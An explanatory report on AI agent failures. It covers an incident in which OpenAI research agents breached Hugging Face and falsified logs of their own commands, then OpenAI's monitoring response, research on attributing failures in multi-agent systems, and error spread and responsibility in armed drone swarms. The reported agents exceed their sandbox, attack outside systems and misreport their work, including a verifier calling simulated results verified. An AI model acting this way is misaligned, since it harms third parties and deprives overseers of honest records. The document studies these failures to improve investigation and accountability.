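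OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs in progress and blocked new ones. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and put the model's weights (the numbers that define it) in restricted storage. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

The longer-term changes address both causes. To limit spread, OpenAI removed the package store from the test environment, restricted network access and required stronger isolation for risky work. It plans to weaken the tendency by discouraging this kind of behaviour in training and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the monitor's most severe alerts is false. This reverses the default of 27 June,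 when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has also said it will specify who can decide to pause an activity.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents openly described what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor with knowledge of this incident, so detecting the same behaviour again is an easier test than detecting something new.

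Other organisations had also left weaknesses that the agents used. Hugging Face's software had flaws, some of its users had exposed their credentials, and the package store came from another company, JFrog. The agents launched part of the attack from a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company's own platform was not compromised. These weaknesses help explain how the attack succeeded, but OpenAI alone had started the agents and could have stopped them after the earlier warnings.

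### Inquiries from outside

The METR and Redwood investigation gave the public far more detail than it would otherwise have had. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered how their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. OpenAI had to explain itself to investigators who could judge its explanation but could not impose consequences, and who had no mandate to assess its safeguards or its response.

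In September 2026, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is conducting a broader inquiry. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, so the incident cannot have been the original reason for it. Any FTC action against OpenAI may therefore concern something other than Hugging Face.

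## Finding which unit caused a collective failure

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had about 1,300 transcripts and still could not determine how far the agents had led each other into it. Developers have a smaller version of this problem whenever a team of agents returns a wrong answer. The log may contain every message, but the decisive mistake can be dozens of steps before the answer. On the best-known test, recent automated tools identify the right agent in about two-thirds of failures and the exact step in fewer than half. Better tools can only partly solve the problem, because "the unit that caused the failure" has no single meaning when several units contributed.

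### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced that test, called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of agent teams failing to answer real-world questions. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled for each question, and have at most ten steps. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer and three other agents. For each log, a tool has to identify the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

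An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. In the purchasing team that used a price of €12 instead of €21, the decisive error is agent 1's misreading. If a fourth agent had been assigned to check prices and had skipped the check, correcting that lapse would also have prevented the purchase. Agent 1's misreading would still be the decisive error because it came first. This rule suits a developer deciding where to start repairs, but it would be a poor way to decide who should answer for the overspending.

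Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them. They judged what a correction would have achieved but did not rerun the teams to check.

The 2025 paper tested simple tools based on GPT-4o. The tool that read the whole log at once was best at naming the faulty agent, and the one that read one step at a time was best at finding the faulty step. Later tools first identify which steps fed into the answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces the wrong answer back through the information it was based on and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It then asks the model which of up to four corrections would have prevented the failure. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) links steps through handoffs between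 agents and through recurring numbers or phrases.

| Study and logs | Correct answer supplied to the tool? | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, both kinds of team | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, program-built teams | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, Magentic-One | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, all 184 logs | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
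| Luo and colleagues, 1,140 longer logs | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Random guessing would score about 21% and 12% on the measures in the top row, so the first tools were barely better than chance at finding the step with the error. Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, which suggests that their gain comes from the method rather than a stronger model. The logs in the bottom row are longer, averaging 156 steps, and Luo and colleagues' tool succeeded on only 36% of them, even when they counted any guess within five steps of the error as correct.

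Scores can be far higher on planted errors than on natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 88.5% of cases on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% on a set of natural failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), each case in Who&When Pro comes from injecting one error into a successful run, and is kept only if the outcome changes to failure. Its labels therefore rest on a comparison between two runs, which the original Who&When lacks.

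The gap between 88.5% and 27.1% is only partly due to some failures being planted. The planted failures that Duan and colleagues took from Who&When Pro have logs of about 6 records each, while the natural failures have 27 steps. Their tool also had 6,257 labelled examples of planted failures to learn from, but only 218 of natural ones. A company investigating its own accident will probably have a long log, a natural failure and few labelled examples, so 27.1% is the better guide to what it can expect.

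### Where the errors entered in 95 failed runs

A mistake may enter a team's work well before an agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting was the visible symptom, but the failure began when the agent decided to rename its account instead of looking Alex up in the directory.

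Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of six systems; 88 of the runs came from Who&When. For each run, a separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read the whole log and filled in a form with 38 fields. It had to identify the origin, defined as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and cite the step. It also recorded each hop, a point where the team reused the wrong belief or plan. The median number of hops between origin and symptom was five, with a range of two to eight. In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through the run.

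The study's main weakness is that no human has checked a sample of these annotations, though the experts' labels offer a partial check. Claude placed the origin at the experts' decisive step in 40 of the 88 runs (45%), earlier in 37 and later in 11. Many of the earlier placements make sense because a plan often contained the wrong assumption before any agent acted on it. The 45% match is close to the best tools' score on Who&When, so some of the tools' misses may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question, such as where the error began.

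In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. An investigator who stops after finding where the error began would miss these later chances to prevent the failure.

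Replacing the agent that made the mistake would often not have helped. Claude judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have followed it again.

A text search of all the Who&When logs, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One logs. In 25 of these, the program running the test then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, usually the web surfer. The web surfer may well have made a mistake earlier in the run, but correcting it would not have saved the run if the filter was going to crash the orchestrator anyway. Nor would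 preventing the crash have been enough if the run was already heading for a wrong answer.

### When no single correction would have helped

Who&When relies on the counterfactual test, the ordinary test of causation. Thompson found that this test fails when several events would each have been enough to cause the outcome. If the web surfer's mistake and the crash could each have ruined the run alone, preventing just one of them would not have saved it, so neither passes the test and the failure seems to have no cause.

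Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of a candidate who wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter changed the result. Their solution resembles the one Thompson took from Hart and Honoré. A voter counts as a cause if some change in the other votes would have made that voter decisive. Chockler and Halpern then measure how large that change has to be:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

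A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that voter decisive. In an 11 to 0 vote, five others have to switch before one vote can decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. Anyone who is not a cause of the result has a degree of 0.

The same formula works for ten units that vote on whether to act and do so when at least seven agree.

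| Units that agree | Other votes that must change first (k) | Degree of each unit that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1/4 |

When an action needs votes from seven of ten units and exactly seven agree, any one of them could have stopped it by voting against it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all ten agree, three others would have to change their votes before one unit's vote could stop the action, so each has a degree of 1/4. The degrees add up to 7 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole.

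If one leader decides for the group, the leader has a degree of 1 and the nine followers have 0. These figures apply only to the decision, so a follower that injures someone while carrying out the order is still a cause of the injury.

Chockler and Halpern also propose using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a component has a degree of 1 if the system depends entirely on it. Redundancy, which protects a group from one bad unit, therefore also lowers every member's degree of responsibility when the whole group goes wrong together.

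The answer depends on what the investigator includes in the model. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Likewise, if two drones send false positions and a third reacts to the first message it receives, an investigator needs the arrival times to know which drone caused the failure.

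In a cascade, the degree of responsibility does not identify the unit where the fault began. Drones 4 to 10 in the row over the field all have a degree of 1, because the car would have escaped damage if any one of them had behaved differently. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition that accounts for what is normal, which would help distinguish drone 4's false broadcast from drone 7's routine move to keep its distance.

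### Why the degree does not measure blame

A unit with a degree of 1 may have worked as its designers intended, because the degree measures only how much the outcome depended on the unit. It doesn't measure what anyone knew, intended or could have done differently.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what a person should have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger.

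Suppose a developer expects half of the ten-unit group's wrong decisions to pass with exactly seven votes and half with all ten. Given those expectations, each agreeing unit's vote has a degree of blame of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.625. This is not moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. The calculation also leaves out the person who chose seven as the threshold, unless the investigator adds that choice to the model.

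### Dividing the blame for a loss

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to anything, but someone who has to share out a loss needs numbers that do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from the gap between how well a team could have performed and how well it did. They consider several conditions for dividing that gap fairly, including these four:

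- The shares add up to the whole loss (efficiency).
- Agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal shares (symmetry).
- An agent that contributes nothing gets no blame (invariance).
- An agent does not get more blame for performing better while the others stay the same (performance monotonicity).

They prove that no method can satisfy all four. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, satisfies the first three. It is the average of what correcting an agent adds, taken over every possible order of correcting the agents one after another. But in one of their simulations, an agent that could override its partner's moves did not receive its lowest blame under this method when it acted on a correct picture of its partner. An agent trained to minimise its blame could therefore learn to perform worse.

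The choice of method affects how much blame the robots receive in total. In a simple example, four robots watch a machine that stops only if enough of them report a fault. None reports the fault, and the machine suffers €100 of damage. The table gives the total blame under four methods that Triantafyllou and colleagues studied. Each robot receives a quarter of that total.

| Reports needed to stop the machine | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
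|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €400 | €50 | €100 |
| 2 | €100 | €0 | €150 | €73 |
| 3 | €100 | €0 | €150 | €33 |
| 4 | €100 | €0 | €50 | €7 |

Marginal contribution, the plain counterfactual test, measures how much each robot could have saved alone. This is the full €100 for every robot if one report is enough, but zero if two are needed. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every possible group of other robots, so its total can exceed the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation so that the total never exceeds the loss. It splits what each group could have saved among its members, then averages over all groups. However, it leaves most of the loss unassigned when many robots had to act together.

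The choice between these methods depends on how the blame will be used, and cannot be settled by calculation alone. An arbitrator who must divide the full €100 needs shares that add up to €100. A developer who uses blame to train robots has more reason to require that a robot's blame never increases when its performance improves.

This work concerns a team's average performance. A follow-up, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), deals with specific events in a single run, which is closer to what an accident investigator needs.

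Investigators are also often unsure how a unit normally behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never increase the blame an agent gets. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, calculating the Shapley value from a best guess of the agents' behaviour typically blamed an agent too much. A method that met the condition never overblamed an agent, but it assigned less blame as uncertainty grew. That would be a problem if the company that might have to pay also kept the records, because poor records would reduce its units' share of the blame. A rule based on this method would need a separate penalty for missing logs.

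### What a log must contain

To reconstruct how a failure spread, an investigator needs to know at least five things about each step. The example of the drones over the field shows why each of them is needed.

| Entry | What it establishes in the drone accident |
|---|---|
| Identity of the unit | Drone 5 was the first to make a needless move |
| Time | Drone 5 moved after the false broadcast and before drone 6 |
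| Input | Drone 5 received a position two metres too far east |
| Source of each message | The position came from drone 4 |
| Decision | Drone 5 moved east to restore the gap |

If the record omits the input drone 5 acted on, its move looks like a fault in drone 5. If the record includes the input but not its source, the investigator knows that the position was wrong but not which drone to inspect. Step numbers cannot replace agent identities because, as Duan and colleagues point out, several agents may act in the same round, so their records share one number.

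The log should also show which version of each component was in use. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. The system collects the complete run, each tool's results, the agent's instructions, and recent changes to the instructions and tools. Where possible, it then replays the failure while changing only the model, only the instructions or only the tools. These replays are much better evidence than a model's opinion about what a correction would have done. If they cannot isolate one cause, the system labels the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause, two labels that Who&When lacks.

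The content-filter crashes show that a log must also cover the program that runs the agents. The units should not be able to edit the log, because some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified records of their own commands.

Even a complete, unaltered log cannot prove that its inputs were true. Drone 5's log would contain an accurate copy of the message, the correct sender and time, and a sensible response, but the position would still be wrong by two metres. Drone 4's log would contain the same false position, because drone 4 was using it too.

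Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) argues that a good record from a swarm of military drones can show when the sensors disagreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion and whether that conclusion wavered. But an enemy who distorts the swarm's picture of its surroundings gradually over weeks can leave orderly, consistent records. Oktenli therefore treats protecting the inputs as a separate duty from protecting the log.

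To check an input, an investigator needs evidence that did not come through the same channel, such as the security camera footage in Melbourne. The purchasing team could save a copy of the supplier's page when agent 1 reads it, because the price may change before anyone investigates. Comparing the units' logs is not enough if the units share a source, such as a wrong map.

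## How errors can spread in armed drone swarms

How far one drone's mistake can spread through an armed swarm depends on what information the drones share and on the rule that turns their separate readings into an attack. Outsiders investigating a failure seldom have any logs to compare. Most public accounts come from companies that sell the drones, armed forces at war, or people who examine the wreckage. These sources use the word "swarm" for anything from a hundred drones with a pilot each to ten drones without pilots.

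### What armies are using

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases across several time zones with roughly 100 small drones, which it had smuggled close to their targets in wooden containers. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to Burak Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute, though the attack looked like the work of a swarm. If that report is right, a pilot who mistook a fuel truck for a bomber would have wasted one drone, and the others would have flown on to their own targets.

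In the small swarms now at the front, one person chooses targets for several drones. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist in 2026, describes two Ukrainian systems. With Sine Engineering's Pasika, drones fly themselves to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them what to strike. With Swarmer's system, the operator finds a target with a scout drone, and bomber drones attack it automatically. Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one scout and two bombers.

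Swarmer also says it has tested up to 25 drones together. A National Guard operator calls Pasika highly effective against massed assaults, but the article mentions no independent test of either system. Even when a human chooses the target, an error can affect more than one drone. If Swarmer's operator mistakes a civilian van for an army one, both bombers attack it.

In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy makes the boldest claim, that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 to destroy whatever they found. Tom's Hardware adds that he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and that piloted drones later surveyed the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck" among the losses. Small Wars Journal introduces the claim with "if true", calls the mission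 a one-off test, and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

Nobody appears to have confirmed the account independently. According to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the drones sent back no video, so the survey could show what they had destroyed but not what they had detected. It is also unclear whether the ten drones coordinated. If they exchanged no data, an error in one could not have spread to the others, though a flaw in shared software could still have made all ten attack the wrong target.

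### Three rules for acting on an identification

Oktenli distinguishes three rules for turning many drones' readings into one action. Engineers and commanders choose the rule before the swarm flies. An invented example shows how the rules differ. Five drones pass a tractor, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher and an 80% chance of recognising a real launcher.

Under the first rule, the group attacks only when every drone has met its own threshold for identifying a target. If drone 3 alone mistakes the tractor for a launcher, the group does not attack. All five drones make the mistake together only about once in 3 million times (0.05^5). But the attack also stops if one drone fails to recognise a real launcher, so the group would attack only a third of the launchers it found.

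Under the second rule, the operation succeeds when enough drones reach their targets. The rule doesn't check whether the drones identified those targets correctly. Drone 3's mistake doesn't spread to the others, but nothing stops Drone 3 from attacking the tractor alone, and the operation can still count as a success if the others hit launchers. A designer could apply the count to the identifications instead, for example by requiring three of the five drones to agree before any of them attacks.

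Under the third rule, one drone leads and the rest follow. Drone 3's mistake has no effect if it is a follower, but if it is the leader, all five drones attack the tractor.

| Rule | Chance of an attack on the tractor | Drones in that attack | Chance that at least three attack a real launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must identify the target | 0.00003% | 5 | 33% |
| Each acts alone, and three must succeed | 23% | Usually 1 | 94% |
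| Three of the five must agree | 0.1% | 5 | 94% |
| One leads and four follow | 5% | 5 | 80% |

Drones that act alone and drones that follow a leader attack tractors by mistake at the same average rate, one drone for every four tractors. Mistakes are rarer with a leader, but each one sends five drones to attack the same spot.

The low figures for agreement hold only if the drones make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when all five run the same software. If a tenth of the mistakes have a shared cause, the beta-factor formula gives a 1 in 200 chance that all five misidentify the tractor, instead of 1 in 3 million. Shared data has a similar effect. Suppose the drones mark what they detect on a common map, and each checks the map before deciding whether it has met its threshold. Once drone 3 has marked a launcher, the other four may only be repeating its reading when they agree.

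Oktenli thinks Ukrainian drone teams came close to following the first rule early in the war, with people confirming each target. The same misleading video feed can still deceive several human observers, even though they have no software flaw in common.

### The V2U's queue

The Russian V2U attack drone appears to use a queue, in which each drone bases its actions on what the one ahead does. According to The Straits Times, the drones have wings of different colours. A red drone might attack the most important target, an orange one the second, and so on. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow.

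The article does not spell out the exact rule, but such a failure could unfold like this:

1. Red, orange, yellow and green drones approach four vehicles, one for each drone.
2. Smoke hides the red drone from the orange one for a few seconds.
3. The orange drone treats the red one as lost and heads for the first vehicle.
4. The yellow drone, which can see the orange one clearly, moves up to the second vehicle, and the green drone moves up to the third.
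5. The red drone is still flying, so two drones attack the first vehicle and none attacks the fourth.

The orange drone wrongly treats drones it cannot reach as failed, although no drone in this example has a broken part. Amazon's storage nodes made the same mistake in 2011 with nodes they could not reach.

The queue can also repeat a wrong identification. If the red drone mistakes a delivery van for an army truck and misses it, the orange drone may attack the van too. This depends on whether the orange drone's own software has to recognise the target first.

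The evidence for the queue is thin. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays an account by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, of an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said the drones circled, recognised each other by their wing colours, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. In Calibre Defence's version, only one drone had coloured markings, which would not be enough for a queue based on colour. Even if the account is accurate, the drones could have attacked the market because they followed one that was wrong or because all seven had the same flaw.

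Ukraine's military intelligence says the Russian V2U drone can find and select targets by itself, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The agency did not address swarming. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" used the V2U as a fully autonomous weapon and that the drones coordinate by visual markings. CSIS checked open sources against interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. It reports that intercepted drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, but UNITED24 Media says operators can take over through a mobile-phone SIM card. The two may be describing different versions of the drone.

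### Jamming and false data

A radio jammer can silence many radio-linked drones at once, so designers have to decide in advance how the others will treat a silent drone. If all five must agree and silence counts as a refusal, an enemy could stop the whole group by jamming one drone. If the group instead leaves silent drones out of the count, jamming every link would remove the need for agreement, because each drone would count only itself. The chance of an attack on the tractor would then rise from 1 in 3 million to 23%.

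A drone that sends false data can do more damage than one that stops transmitting, because the other drones may act on the data. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes how counterfeit satellite signals could make drones fix on false positions or fly into each other. If the signals reach the whole swarm, the drones' errors have a common cause. But suppose the signals fool only one drone, which places itself 200 metres east of its real position. It will then report a launcher 200 metres too far east, and any drone that attacks those coordinates without first checking the target will hit whatever is there.

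Jamming also deprives investigators of evidence. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. He describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator. If several drones had been involved instead of one, investigators would also have needed to find out whether one had misled the rest.

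### Taking over a lost drone's target

Armed forces want swarms partly because a swarm can lose any one member and carry on. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) traces this idea through US military research. One programme it lists is Perdix, a swarm of tiny drones that fighter jets drop from their flare canisters. The US Air Force began testing Perdix in the mid-2010s.

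With Nemyx, a newer system, the operator selects a target and the software does the rest. Lorenz Meier, head of Nemyx's maker, Auterion, says that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. In January 2026, the Pentagon released a video of drones using Nemyx to hit targets in quick succession, but successful hits do not show how the software handles a wrong target.

When drones automatically take over from those that are stopped, the swarm keeps attacking even if the target is wrong. Suppose air defences stop each attacking drone half the time. A single drone sent at the wrong building has a 50% chance of hitting it. If four more can take over in turn, the chance that one of them hits the building rises to about 97%.

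The swarm also needs information about why a drone dropped out. For example, a drone might break off its attack on a truck because it detects children nearby, then lose its radio link before reporting them. If the other drones register only that a drone was lost, the next one will attack the truck. Requiring each replacement to identify the target again would reduce this risk but take longer. Asking the operator again would be safer still, but jamming may make that impossible.

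### A stalled boat in a Navy test

A unit that stops can endanger the others even if they do not take over its work. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit the side of the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The account is fairly reliable on what happened, because Reuters obtained videos and two sources verified them.

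The cause is less certain, but one anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including communication problems between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The person also blamed these problems for an accident weeks earlier, when an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain had to be rescued from the water. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

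A boat that stopped on purpose after detecting a fault would create the same obstacle as the stalled boat, though Reuters does not describe the stall as a fail-safe stop. A fail-safe stop would protect the group only if the boats behind received a warning or could see the stopped boat in time to turn. The two boats in the collision came from rival companies, so neither company could have ensured this alone.

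### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It may soon change, because a presidential memorandum ordered an update on 5 June 2026, due within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but on 27 September the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* that the new text was still not public. The requirements below therefore come from the 2023 version.

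The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. Together, the checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy that adapts, and that its design minimises the probability and consequences of failure. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further input from the operator.

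The directive also calls for protection against tampering and hacking to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or things the operators did not mean to target. Displays must give clear feedback on the system's status, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The pilot in Melbourne lacked clear feedback when hundreds of separate error messages obscured the wind problem.

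A jammed drone cannot ask for input, so under these rules it has to end its attack. If the swarm reassigns targets automatically, another drone could then attack the same one. The swarm would comply with the directive's purpose only if the order to stop also kept the other drones from attacking that target.

Most autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A system like Nemyx, whose operator selects the target, would probably count as semi-autonomous. The testing requirements would still apply, but the senior officials might never examine its rule for taking over targets.

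### Why testing one drone is not enough

The directive's policy section sets requirements for a "system" but none specifically for swarms. If the Pentagon treats the whole swarm as the system, realistic tests have to include the group. But every drone in a swarm could be approved without anyone having tested them together if the Pentagon treats each one as a separate system. Testing drones individually would miss the V2U's queue problem, which occurs when a drone loses sight of the one ahead of it.

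Group tests are expensive and cannot cover every case. In a queue of seven drones, each of the six followers can either see its predecessor or not, which makes 64 combinations. With 25 drones there are nearly 17 million, so testers have to rely on samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 missions will fail, they need about 300 missions without a failure, or 7,500 drone flights for a swarm of 25. Simulation is cheaper, but it helps only if it reproduces the smoke and jamming that cause failures.

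The decline in Bjerknes and Winfield's model suggests that the result may not hold for a larger swarm, either. The directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, but it does not list changes in the number of drones.

Oktenli proposes a check that needs no test flights. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already review the legality of new weapons, and he wants that review to cover the rule for combining the drones' readings. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to identify where human judgement enters in each mode of operation. This check would reveal a rule that lets one leader commit every follower, but not a software flaw that all the drones share.

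Since tests cannot cover everything, monitoring after deployment matters more for swarms than for single weapons. A fault that appears only when 25 drones fly together could first occur in combat, and without monitoring, the next swarm would fly with the same fault. The directive requires monitoring for changes that call for new tests, and a separate 2021 Pentagon memo encourages continuous monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a small sample of the Pentagon's more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

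## Who is responsible for an attack by a swarm

Drones that share what they detect can kill civilians without anyone intending it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame for such deaths, and a criminal court might find nobody guilty. The state that sent the drones can still be legally responsible, because a state's responsibility does not usually depend on what one person intended.

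Suppose a commander sends five drones to destroy rocket launchers in an area ten kilometres wide. Each drone searches its own section. Drone 1 mistakes a bus with a loaded roof rack for a launcher and marks it on the shared map. The other four accept the mark without checking it, and all five attack, killing twelve passengers. No drone had a broken component, and tests had suggested that about one mission in 200 would hit the wrong target.

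### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), using the example of an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Applied to the bus, their combined argument has six steps:

1. A person is to blame for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
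2. The programmers could not have foreseen this attack. The drones learned to recognise launchers from examples, and nobody wrote a rule that picks out a bus with a roof rack.
3. The commander ordered an attack on launchers but did not control which objects the drones would treat as launchers.
4. The drones cannot be to blame, because they do not understand what they did and cannot suffer punishment.
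5. Nobody else had more control or foresight than these three.
6. Therefore nobody is to blame for the deaths.

Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting the responsibility gap. Sparrow added the premise that killing in war is wrong unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He concluded that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

Neither philosopher claims that every accident leaves a gap in responsibility. Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent, so his argument applies only when everyone took reasonable care. He also has in mind a weapon that makes its own choices, so he compares blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their adult child does. Current drones probably do not choose in that sense, but Matthias's argument requires only that a machine's makers cannot predict its behaviour,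 which is true of the five drones.

The first step is the weakest because it is unclear how much a person has to foresee. A drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit, but we blame him because he could foresee hitting someone. The commander could not have foreseen the attack on this bus, but she knew that about one mission in 200 would go wrong.

### Whether a swarm adds anything new

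A swarm adds contributors. One company may have trained the software that recognises launchers, another may have written the shared map, and an officer may have decided that one mark on the map was enough to justify an attack. This worsens the problem of many hands, which existed before swarms.

Groups of people also pass on each other's mistakes. In July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. A crew member had wrongly identified the plane as an F-14 fighter, and others in the ship's control room accepted the identification. People could ask what each crew member should have checked without a new theory of responsibility.

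The difference is that an officer on the *Vincennes* could have doubted the report, while drones 2 to 5 followed a rule that gave them no way to question the mark. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli points out that after an attack, a commander cannot find a human decision that the design never required. But a fixed rule can also make it easier to identify who is responsible, because someone decided that four drones should act on a single mark and could easily have foreseen that the mark might be wrong.

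Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody chose the swarm's rule for combining readings. The drones might have learned to trust each other's marks during joint training, or two companies' products might interact in a way that neither company tested. Matthias's argument would then apply to the spread of the error as well as to the original mistake. A swarm adds a new problem only if this rule is unpredictable. In most designs, a swarm adds contributors and a decision that investigators might overlook.

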